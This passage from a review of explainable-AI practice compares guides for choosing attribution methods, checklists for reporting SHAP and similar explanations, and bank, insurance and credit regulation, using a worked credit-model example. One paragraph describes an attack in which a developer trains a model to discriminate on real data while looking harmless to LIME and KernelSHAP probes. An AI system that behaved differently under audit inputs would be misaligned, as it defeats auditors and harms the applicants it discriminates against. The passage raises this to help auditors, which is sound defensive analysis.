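- A rejected applicant gets a contrastive explanation, which covers what would have to be different for another outcome.
- A bank executive gets a simpler stand-in for the whole model.

The tree from Arya and colleagues makes people state what they want explained, but it is too coarse to prevent misuse. It puts heatmaps, LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals on the same branch, for post hoc explanations of a single prediction in terms of features. A rejected applicant could follow every step correctly and end up with SHAP values, which do not show what to change. The tree also has no step for correlated features. Arya and colleagues do not claim it is perfect or complete.

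In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) start with who needs the explanation, then consider what to explain and how to present it. They match counterfactuals to the people a decision affects, circuit tracing to developers, and probes to validators. But a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe finds, so knowing someone's role is not enough to choose a method. The framework does include each group's goals, and Dhar and colleagues note that one person can have several roles.

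### Selecting by kind of association

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise guidance for scientists who want to learn about the world from a model. A doctor might ask whether a blood marker is informative about a disease by itself, or whether it adds information to the markers already measured.

No single importance score can show both whether a marker is informative by itself and whether it adds information to the other markers, because either can be true without the other. A copy of an informative marker is informative by itself but adds nothing to the original. Conversely, suppose a disease occurs if and only if exactly one of two markers is present, and each marker is equally likely to be present or absent. Neither marker is informative alone, but together they determine whether the patient has the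 disease.

| Method | Procedure | What a non-zero result implies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one covariate in (LOCI) | Train a model on this feature alone and compare it with a constant guess | The feature is informative by itself, if the models are the best possible |
| Leave one covariate out (LOCO) | Retrain without the feature | The feature adds to the others, if both models are the best possible |
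| Conditional importance | Scramble the feature but keep its relationship with the other features | The feature adds to the others |
| Permutation importance | Scramble the feature freely | The feature is informative by itself, but only if it is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome |

The condition for permutation importance rarely holds. Ewald and colleagues show why it matters using the model $f = x_1 - x_2$, where the two features are identical and unrelated to the outcome. The model always predicts zero. Scrambling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 2 although it is useless. The same thing happened when they trained a linear regression on simulated data. It learned the terms $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical features, and permutation importance marked both as relevant although neither was related to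 the outcome.

In the same simulation, the outcome was $X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5$ plus noise, and $X_3$ was almost a copy of $X_4$. LOCI correctly found $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ informative by themselves. LOCO picked out only $X_5$, which Ewald and colleagues count as the right answer. But $X_4$ adds something too, because the outcome depends on it directly. By their formula, the best model's squared error rises by about 0.02 without $X_4$ and by about 2 without $X_5$. The rise without $X_4$ is so small because $X_3$ can replace it. A feature's LOCO score may therefore be near zero only because the data contain a near-copy of that feature.

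Ewald and colleagues add that scientists can test for associations directly in the data, without assuming that a model is the best possible. For those who do use a model, *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) provides R software for feature importance and statistical inference.

### Selecting by data type and field

Sarpong and Commey list preferred attribution methods for each type of data. For tables, they suggest TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP or LIME, with interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tree models. They suggest also discussing conditional values when features have a meaningful structural link, for instance when one column is a function of another. For images, their list includes Integrated Gradients and GradCAM, and they warn that an all-black baseline is almost always wrong. For large language models, they list no preferred method and call attribution an open problem.

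Such a table helps an analyst avoid methods that do not suit the data, but everyone with tabular data on borrowers gets the same recommendation, whatever they want to know. This is partly because Sarpong and Commey cover only attributions, not counterfactuals.

Guidance for particular fields is less developed. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (2024) reviews methods and common pitfalls, and describes the field's guidelines as generally underdeveloped. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) organises methods by stage of work for engineers who replace slow simulations with fast approximate models. Engineers first use global methods to find the variables that matter, then local ones to examine a failure or a promising design. Palar and colleagues warn that standard methods often struggle with the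 highly correlated inputs common in engineering.

### The selection problem

All these guides require users to know what kind of question they have. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users often don't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Different methods answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a given uncertainty.
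2. People express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but most software makes them, or a developer, pick a method.
3. Users cannot be expected to translate reliably from one to the other.
4. They will therefore sometimes pick a method that cannot help them.

Vlases and Morrison call it the selection problem when a user chooses a method $\hat e$ that would not resolve the user's uncertainty $\omega$. Formally, $\hat e \notin E^*(\omega)$, where $E^*(\omega)$ is the set of methods that would resolve it.

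The third step needs the most evidence. Vlases and Morrison cite a list of typical user questions that other researchers compiled to help designers, and a study in which people found some of those questions hard to tell apart. These sources make the step plausible but do not show how often users choose badly, which Vlases and Morrison leave to future research.

Vlases and Morrison propose letting a language model choose the method. A doctor would type a question about a scan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass it to one of four explanation tools. They have not tested whether the model picks suitable tools or whether the system helps anyone.

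The language model would have the same difficulty as a human adviser, because it has only the user's words. A user who asks "Why was I refused?" could want the main reasons, a way to get approved, or grounds to complain. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask follow-up questions, which would help. But a user who cannot choose a method will probably not notice when the language model chooses the wrong one. Developers would therefore need to test it on questions for which suitable methods are already known before anyone relied on it.

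### One credit model and three questions

Sarpong and Commey describe a credit model that is useful for comparing the guides. Its boosted trees predict default from 14 features, two of which, income and the debt-to-income ratio, have a correlation of 0.71. Suppose another feature is the number of collection calls, which the lender makes only after a borrower has fallen behind. This is leaked data, because the number will always be zero for new applicants.

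**The validator** asks whether a leaked variable drives the model. Interventional SHAP values over many borrowers show which features the model uses, and permutation importance shows how much of its accuracy depends on each. Either method should rank collection calls, the leaked variable, near the top.

LOCO would be a bad choice here because, like ROAR, it tests a retrained model. If the data also include collection fees, that model can use them instead of the calls. The correlation between income and the debt ratio creates a similar problem for conditional importance. In a linear model with normally distributed features, if each of the two is correlated only with the other, the score of each falls to

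$$1 - 0.71^2 \approx 0.50$$

of its ordinary permutation importance. The ranking could change even though the model is the same. Once the validator suspects the calls, the next steps are to find out when the lender records them, set them to zero and run the model again.

**The applicant** asks what to change. SHAP values compare the applicant with other borrowers and, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, need not show what a small change would do. A counterfactual does, but only if it respects the link between the features. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the model gives these results:

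| Income | Yearly debt payments | Debt ratio | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 (now) | £16,000 | 40% | 30% | Refused |
| £50,000 | £20,000 | 40% | 24% | Refused |
| £50,000 | £16,000 | 32% | 18% | Approved |
| £40,000 | £12,000 | 30% | 19% | Approved |

Software that raises income but keeps the debt ratio fixed tests the second row, which assumes that the applicant also takes on £4,000 of new payments. It would report to the applicant that an income of £50,000 is not enough. But if the applicant's debts stay the same, raising income to £50,000 lowers the ratio to 32% and leads to approval.

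If the software used the correlation of 0.71 to fill in the debt ratio, it would move the ratio in the wrong direction, because borrowers with higher incomes tend to have higher debt ratios, while a raise lowers this applicant's ratio. The software needs to calculate the ratio with the arithmetic that connects the two columns. It should also offer both approved options, in line with Wachter and colleagues' advice to give several counterfactuals.

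**The economist** asks what causes default. Neither SHAP values nor counterfactuals can answer this, because both describe the model. Losing a job can lower someone's income, raise their debt ratio and make it harder for them to repay. The model can then predict default well from the debt ratio, but this doesn't establish whether lower payments would prevent default.

To find out, the lender could offer lower monthly payments to a random half of its new borrowers and compare default rates. With existing records, the economist would have to identify and measure whatever influences both debt and default. The records also cover only people who received a loan, who may differ from those refused. A readable model would not remove these difficulties. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes an interpretable model that credit lenders could use, warns against treating the model's rules as causal thresholds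 without checking them against domain knowledge.

The guides differ in what they recommend to these three people.

| Person | Arya and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | A stand-in for the whole model, or plots of it | Gradient attributions, LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals or probes | TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP or LIME |
| Applicant | Contrastive explanations, counterfactuals, LIME or SHAP | Counterfactuals | TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP or LIME |
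| Economist | No branch for causes | No group with this goal | A separate causal model |

Each guide gives good advice to at least one of the three people, but none gives all three a suitable method and rules out the unsuitable ones. The collection fees, the arithmetic behind the debt ratio and the missing data on refused applicants determined which methods were suitable. An analyst has to know the dataset to find these details.

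### Whether the guides improve choices

Most of the support for these guides comes from proofs, simulations and invented cases. Ewald and colleagues prove what an importance score implies, but this does not show that scientists who read the guide choose better methods. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a report on the first two years of IBM's software, describes a web demonstration that gives different explanations to three people involved in a loan application. The demonstration cannot show that these people would have chosen worse without it.

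Researchers could test a guide directly and fairly simply by giving data scientists several models with planted faults and a question about each, letting a random half use the guide, and counting how many in each group reach the right conclusion. The closest evidence so far comes from Adebayo and colleagues' study of hidden shortcuts. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned about a possible shortcut and had a method that tests for a named concept. This suggests that a method matched to a specific question can improve decisions. However, the researchers chose the method, so the study does not show that a guide would help people choose it themselves.

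Some critics doubt that anyone can give good advice on choosing a method, because ordinary models have no known correct explanation to check a method's output against. Liu and Udell had to use the most common ranking in place of the true one. Different quality scores also favour different methods. Sarpong and Commey write that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties one prefers.

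This is a good objection to any guide that claims to name the best method overall, but the credit case did not require ranking the methods. A counterfactual suits the applicant because it gives a change that would reverse the decision, and LOCO does not suit the validator because it requires retraining the model. Both facts follow from how the methods work, so one can establish them without knowing the true explanation.

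More than one method can fit a question. For example, LOCO and conditional importance both measure what a feature adds to the others, and Ewald and colleagues say it is unclear which is better in practice. LOCO requires a second model, and conditional importance requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another. To choose between them, an analyst can simulate data with a known answer and correlations similar to those in the real dataset, then check which method recovers the answer.

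## Checklists for reporting explanations

Even a suitable method's results are of little use to readers who don't know how the analyst ran it. Suppose a lender reports that late payments added 0.4 to an applicant's predicted risk of default. If SHAP explained the probability, 0.4 means 40 percentage points. But software for boosted trees often explains the log-odds, and on that scale 0.4 raises a risk of 10% to only about 14%. A reader who doesn't know which output the lender explained can't interpret or reproduce the number.

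Sarpong and Commey write that a paper that leaves out such choices "has reported an underdetermined quantity". They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions.

### Ten items in three blocks

The first three items cover the question, the next four the method, and the last three the evidence. For each item, the table also lists a mistake that the item could expose.

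| Item | What to state | Example of a mistake | Kind of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, its training data and the output explained | Reading log-odds as percentage points | Settings |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Comparing one column for race with a whole category | Settings |
| 3 | The baseline or reference data | Reading a comparison with a £60,000 earner as a comparison with the average | Settings |
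| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Reading a conditional value of ½ as proof that the formula uses the postcode | Settings |
| 5 | The path from the baseline, or how the method samples subsets | Treating two exact results as a contradiction when the methods took different paths | Settings |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method has and lacks | Dividing up a prediction with plain gradients, which do not add up to it | Wrong method |
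| 7 | The number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error | Taking the top feature of one noisy run as the main reason | Settings |
| 8 | The result of a sanity check | Debugging a network with a heatmap that hardly depends on its weights | Wrong method |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Relying on an explanation that changes with tiny changes to the input | Wrong method or settings |
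| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply in this case | Reading an attribution as a cause | Unsupported conclusion |

Six of the ten items deal with settings, and only the last directly concerns what readers may conclude. Despite the name of the first block, no item covers what the reader wants to know or what the author concludes from the explanation. Sarpong and Commey want a report to let readers decide whether the attribution suits the user's question, but readers have to work out that question themselves.

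### A full report and a one-line statement

To show how short a report can be, Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for the boosted-tree credit model with 14 features.

| Items | Report for the credit model |
|---|---|
| 1 | Boosted trees; the probability of default for one applicant |
| 2 | The 14 columns of the dataset |
| 3 | 1,000 reference cases from the training data |
| 4 and 5 | Interventional value function, calculated exactly with TreeSHAP |
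| 6 | Seven properties, including that the shares add up to the prediction |
| 7 | No sampling error |
| 8 | Passes: cosine similarity below 0.1 to the attribution under random weights |
| 9 | Infidelity of 0.012 when the inputs receive random noise |
| 10 | Income and the debt ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Published accounts often give much less detail. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, summarise another team's model, which predicts *E. coli* infections in intensive care. They write that the team evaluated it with SHAP, "revealing gender, age, sepsis, sedative use, and potassium levels as key predictors". That sentence does not specify which output SHAP explained, which value function it used or how much the ranking varied between runs, though the team's own paper may give more detail.

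The missing reference data could matter a great deal for this model. Only 7.9% of the patients had the infection, and the team removed uninfected patients from the training data to balance the two groups. SHAP compared each patient with a group in which about half were infected if it used the balanced data as its reference, but only 7.9% were infected if it used all the patients. This difference could change the ranking of the features.

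Readers may also take the one-line statement as causal, which Zhang and colleagues warn against. Very ill patients tend to receive more sedatives, so a doctor should not conclude from the ranking that less sedation would prevent infections.

The credit report is far better, but it has gaps even by the checklist's own standard. It gives no measure of stability, which item 9 requires, and does not mention how the values were prepared for display. Some of its entries also raise questions:

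- **Infidelity.** The score of 0.012 looks tiny, but it is an average squared error. Its square root is about 0.11, so the attributions typically mispredict the change in the probability of default by 11 percentage points. This may reflect a poor fit between the score and the method, because infidelity treats attributions as slopes and SHAP values are shares of a difference.
- **Sampling error.** TreeSHAP is exact for the 1,000 reference cases, but another 1,000 would give slightly different values. If a feature's contribution varies between reference cases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$ points. That is small, but enough to swap two features that are nearly tied.
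- **The sanity check.** Decision trees have split points and leaf values rather than the weights of a neural network, and the report does not say which of these were randomized.
- **Correlated features.** Sarpong and Commey write that interventional SHAP gives income and the debt ratio too little credit for their joint effect. This isn't true in general. The shares of 11 and −10 in the earlier two-feature example add up to the full effect.

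Readers can raise these questions only because the report includes its numbers and choices, whereas the sentence about the infection model contains nothing they can check.

### Fact sheets and explainability cards

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes describing an interpretation method once, for everyone who might use it. A fact sheet covers 36 properties, from the types of data a method accepts to how much an explanation reveals about the training data. It also records whether each entry describes the theory or a particular piece of software, because an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees. Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME as an example.

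The fact sheets cover much of what the ten-item checklist leaves out. They include a list of intended applications, to prevent misuse, and the effect of correlated features. They also address causal readings. "Most explanations are not of a causal nature", and a sheet must make this clear to users when it applies. But a fact sheet for LIME cannot record how many samples a particular bank used, so a study also needs its own report.

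More recent proposals put more weight on test results. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, designed an "explainability card" for medical devices. The four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they offer the card to "spark a dialogue" and not as an FDA requirement. Its descriptive part names the audience, the task, the method's limits and the cases in which it fails. The other part scores the method on four criteria:

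- consistency, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations
- plausibility, or whether the explanation matches what a human expert would point to
- fidelity, or whether it matches the model's internal workings
- usefulness, or whether it helps people do their task

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on a network that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. When they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. One of the two heatmap methods matched the lesions much better than the other.

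A misleading explanation can score high on plausibility, the second result. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful heatmap highlights the tag and gets a low plausibility score, while an unfaithful one that covers the lesion gets a high score. Sarpong and Commey warn that such overlap scores confuse agreement with people and agreement with the model. A card that reports plausibility should therefore always report fidelity too.

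*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) has a shorter list of six items for post hoc explanations: the subset of data, the settings of any stand-in model, quality scores, the variation across baselines and random seeds, the limits on computing time, and any failures the researchers observed. Neither this list nor the ten-item checklist includes the purpose of the explanation. Lin and Liu include it in theirs, asking whether a paper tests faithfulness with methods "aligned with the stated explanatory objective". Under their checklist, an author who explains a loan refusal to help the applicant would have to test whether the change suggested by the explanation leads to approval.

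### What the broader checklists ask

Researchers who build clinical prediction models may already follow TRIPOD+AI, but none of its 52 subitems covers explanations, SHAP or feature importance. Zhang and colleagues write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation". In the checklist published in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), however, item 12e is "Specify all measures and plots used (and their rationale) to evaluate model performance", and item 14 requests a description of how authors addressed fairness.

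Some items still help indirectly. The longer version, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), calls for details of the availability of all code needed to replicate the reported results, which would include the code behind a SHAP plot. It also says authors should not interpret their results beyond what they found. But a study can satisfy TRIPOD+AI without reporting the value function or reference data behind its SHAP ranking.

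Zhang and colleagues propose adding three checks to TRIPOD+AI. Researchers would confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, repeat SHAP on 1,000 resampled datasets or with several random seeds, and ask whether the influential features have a plausible causal role. The repeated runs would reveal unstable feature rankings. The causal check is riskier. A model "fails" it if its main explanations depend on features without a plausible mechanism, so a model that relies on a useful suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example, could fail.

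REFORMS, a checklist for science based on machine learning, doesn't ask about explanations either. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), who present it in *REFORMS*, define its subject as research that uses a model's *performance* as evidence for a scientific claim. A biologist who uses a SHAP ranking as evidence for a claim about genes is doing something different, so the lack of such an item is understandable. Three of the 32 items would still help readers judge an explanation:

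- Authors have to supply the code that produced the reported results.
- They have to give uncertainty estimates, although the item is about performance.
- They have to justify that each feature "is legitimate for the task at hand and does not lead to leakage".

The last of these would expose the collection calls in the credit example before anyone ran an interpretation method.

Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses and performance. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* describes model cards and checklists as useful reporting aids, but finds that current versions do not address problems from data leakage. Model cards describe the model, so a study that explains the model would still need to report how it produced the explanation.

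The two broad checklists have wider backing than the specialised proposals. For TRIPOD+AI, the organisers surveyed researchers, clinicians, editors, regulators and patients in two rounds, with 170 and 200 respondents. Items generally needed 70% agreement to go forward, and a meeting of 28 people settled the disputed ones.

| Instrument | What it describes | Direct questions about explanations | Who agreed on it |
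|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability fact sheets | An interpretation method | Many, including intended uses and causal status | Two researchers |
| Ten-item checklist | A reported attribution | Settings, tests and known weaknesses | Two researchers |
| Explainability card | A method used in a medical device | Context, limits and four quality criteria | Four FDA researchers |
| Zhang and colleagues' additions | A clinical prediction model | Stability and plausibility | Three researchers |
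| REFORMS | A scientific study | None | Its 19 authors, from several fields |
| TRIPOD+AI | A clinical prediction model | None | Survey respondents and a consensus meeting |

Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal and "not a community-ratified standard". An author who follows it can claim to have reported the settings carefully, but not to have met an agreed standard.

### Whether authors follow checklists

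Checklists can change what authors report. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the code and data needed to reproduce the results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. This comparison of two years has no control group, so the checklist may not account for the whole increase.

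A promise to share materials is much less useful than the materials themselves. Of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors said they would provide data on request, 1,669 (93%) did not provide it. Even with the materials, attempts to reproduce results can fail. Two editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers with the authors' help, and succeeded for seven. One obstacle was installing the right versions of the software.

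Publishing a checklist does not ensure that people use it. The first version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, but Collins and colleagues cite many later reviews that found key details missing from prediction studies. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* reaches a similar conclusion about cancer research.

It is harder to show that checklists improve research. The NeurIPS figures measure sharing, not the accuracy of conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues point out that shared code and data have let other researchers find errors, and the same should apply to explanations. A reader with the code for a SHAP plot can change the reference data and see whether the ranking holds. An experiment like the one suggested for selection guides could test whether a checklist prevents misuse. Reviewers would look for planted mistakes in papers with and without a completed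 checklist.

### Objections to checklists

Another checklist adds work for researchers, many of whom already fill in several forms. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that errors keep recurring across fields and will probably get worse without a systematic response. They also removed items that would apply to only a few studies. Most items in a checklist for explanations take one line, as the credit report shows. The sanity check and the quality scores add the most work because they require additional computation.

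*ExECG* (2026) presents a tool for explaining models that read heart recordings. The tool manages the random seeds, parameters and run settings so that researchers can regenerate an explanation under identical conditions. Such a tool could fill in several checklist items automatically, but researchers would still have to judge whether the reference data suit the question.

Authors may also tick the boxes without thinking. NeurIPS, whose instructions are reprinted in *From Training to Deployment* (2026), tries to handle this by requiring authors to justify each answer in a sentence or two. It rejects papers without a checklist, but generally not for an answer of "No". This makes it easier to admit a gap, although reviewers still have to read the justifications. The ten-item checklist is harder to tick mechanically because most of its items require a number or a named choice, such as "1,000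 reference cases from the training data", which a reviewer can check against the code.

Truthful reporting also doesn't rule out a deceptive model. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer trains a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create. The developer could report every setting truthfully, and the explanations would still look harmless. An auditor can at least learn from item 4 how the method alters inputs, and so know to test the model separately on real applicants.

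A report can also be complete even when the method is unsuitable. If the lender sent the credit report to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, it would be nearly as complete but would not answer the applicant's question. Sarpong and Commey accept this limit, since their checklist "does not restrict which attribution methods may be used".

Authors could reduce the problem by adding two lines to the ten items, one for the question and one for the conclusion. In the credit case, the validator could write: "Question: does the model rely on information that we will not have for new applicants? Conclusion: it relies heavily on collection calls; we have not examined what causes default." A reviewer could then check whether the method suits the question and whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

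## What laws, regulators and standards bodies ask for

Reporting checklists are optional for researchers, but banks answer to supervisors, and many lenders must by law tell applicants why they were refused. Rules can prevent misuse by requiring an explanation, by setting out how firms should choose a method, or by requiring a test of the explanation itself. Testing only the model is not enough, because the explanation of an accurate model can still be wrong.

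### Bank supervision in the United States

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011, with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance mentions interpretation methods once. Validators may examine the theory behind a model to check that its design is sound, but the regulators write that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

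A bank can therefore follow SR 26-2 fully without explaining anything. If it uses an interpretability measure, the guidance contains no advice on choosing one and no recommendation to check the result. The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management.

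SR 26-2 covers credit models made of boosted trees but excludes generative AI, such as a language model that drafts loan recommendations, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The change removed an earlier expectation about explanations. A 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three US regulators, called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model's level of explainability suited its use. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), cites the handbook. The OCC rescinded it seven months after the BIS paper appeared, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced SR 26-2.

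The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives one reason for the looser approach: industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that generative AI changes too quickly for any fixed framework. That may justify leaving out language models, but the guidance also offers little on SHAP, which dates from 2017, or on boosted trees, which are older. The OCC plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

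Banks could still use SR 26-2 to justify testing their explanations. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. LIME, which fits a small regression, arguably meets this definition, and so does SHAP when it estimates its values from a sample. The regulators do not mention this reading, but a bank that accepted it would state the purpose of its explanation software, validate the software before use and record its limitations, as it does for other models.

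### Canada, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) gives explanations a much larger role in its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions. Firms set their own explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and the possible effect on customers. Independent reviewers may then confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". Before launch, the firm reviews its requirements and passes explanations to the people who need them. OSFI writes in its letter on the guideline that it added guidance on explainability because stakeholders had asked for more.

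OSFI's guideline does not recommend any interpretation method or ask reviewers to check whether an explanation is faithful. A reviewer could approve a credit model because SHAP produces a clear ranking of features for every applicant, without finding out that the top feature changes from run to run. OSFI expects firms to record the approved uses, limitations and data sources of each model that carries more than negligible risk, but its list does not include the interpretation method or its settings. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline does not prohibit any modelling approach.

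The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and take effect on 7 October 2027, with institutions allowed to phase them in. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over each stage of a model's life take effect on 7 October 2028.

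The November 2025 draft probably matters more for explanations. It includes explainability among its life-cycle controls, according to Baker McKenzie's summary, *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. Firms would decide how much explainability a system needs based on its risk, for instance on how far the final decision relies on AI. The summary mentions no preferred explanation method and no test of the explanation. It does list testing of the AI system and documentation that lets others reproduce the development process.

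Singapore's guidelines cover generative AI and AI agents, which SR 26-2 does not. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles for banks treat a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. A complex model generally gets a higher risk rating and closer checks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, has instead published examples of good practice and areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervisory work, contacts with industry and AI testing schemes.

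### The BIS paper's proposals

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who write in their own names and not for the BIS, point out that under risk-based supervision, firms have to meet the strictest explanation requirements with the models they are least able to explain. This happens because a model that nobody can explain gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, including those on explanation.

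They suggest that for critical decisions, supervisors could require either inherently explainable models or sufficiently informative explanation techniques. They also suggest requiring several techniques for a complex model, because one may not be enough. Firms would set acceptable standards of explainability for each use, and developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one.

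Supervisors might also waive part of the explainability standard for a complex model that performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The waiver would apply only if the gap in explainability was small and the firm added safeguards, such as human oversight and automatic shut-offs. A lender seeking the waiver could exaggerate the benefit of its boosted trees if it compared them only with logistic regression and never tried a GAM.

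According to the paper, explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, and there is no accepted measure of whether they are correct. But the safeguards it proposes focus on the model rather than the explanations. The stability tests, for example, check whether the model's outputs stay consistent under varying conditions. A boosted-tree model would pass if it gave an applicant the same 30% risk every time, even if the main reason in its explanation changed on each run.

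A suite of methods would help with this problem only if the firm stated which question each method is meant to answer. Several methods can agree and still mislead someone looking for risk factors, as in the suppressor example. If the methods disagree, the firm can show its supervisor whichever result it prefers.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also call for supervisors to train their staff, and their own description of LIME shows how easily experts can make mistakes. They write that LIME gives higher weights to risk factors whose outputs are more similar to the original, but the higher weights go to altered copies that are closer to the original case. Read literally, their description would give the most weight to a factor that the model ignores, because changing it leaves the output the same.

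### Shapley values for insurance customers

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors is more specific about methods than the bank supervisors. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its 2025 paper suggests that insurers could use complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. If the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models.

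The same paper gives an example of a SHAP-based explanation an insurer could give a customer: driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These figures may be less clear than they seem. Suppose the insurer calculated them as follows, with the average premium as the baseline.

| Feature | SHAP value | Share of the total, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| Driving history | +£80 | 40% |
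| Vehicle type | +£60 | 30% |
| Location | −£40 | 20% |
| Other | +£20 | 10% |

The customer pays £120 more than average. Location lowered the premium by £40, but a customer who reads "20% impact" will probably assume it raised the price. The customer could also mistake the percentages for shares of the premium. The insurer could avoid both misunderstandings by giving the amounts in pounds, with plus or minus signs, and stating that the comparison is with the average.

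### Reasons for refusing credit in US law

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

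The official commentary on Regulation B also advises on method, which is rare in this field. It describes two ways for a lender using a credit scoring system to select the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give results substantially similar to either of these.

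The two comparisons can produce different reasons. Take a scorecard that adds up points and has a pass mark of 80:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 50 | 85 | 80 |

This applicant is 20 points short on payment history and 15 on the debt ratio when compared with all applicants, so payment history comes first. The debt ratio comes first if the comparison is with applicants who just passed, because the shortfalls are then 12 and 18. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so in a model with 14 features the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the letter includes, as well as their order.

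For a scorecard like this one, each shortfall is an interventional SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the two comparisons use different reference data. Regulation B therefore accepts either choice of reference data, and lenders do not have to tell applicants which they used. Boosted trees do not give each factor its own points, so lenders that use them have to work out an equivalent. Interventional SHAP with one of the two groups as reference data is a natural candidate, but the commentary does not mention it.

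Neither comparison is designed to show what the applicant should change. The second is somewhat closer because it compares the applicant with people who were approved, but confirming that a lower debt ratio would lead to approval requires rerunning the model with that lower ratio.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, and the Court held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

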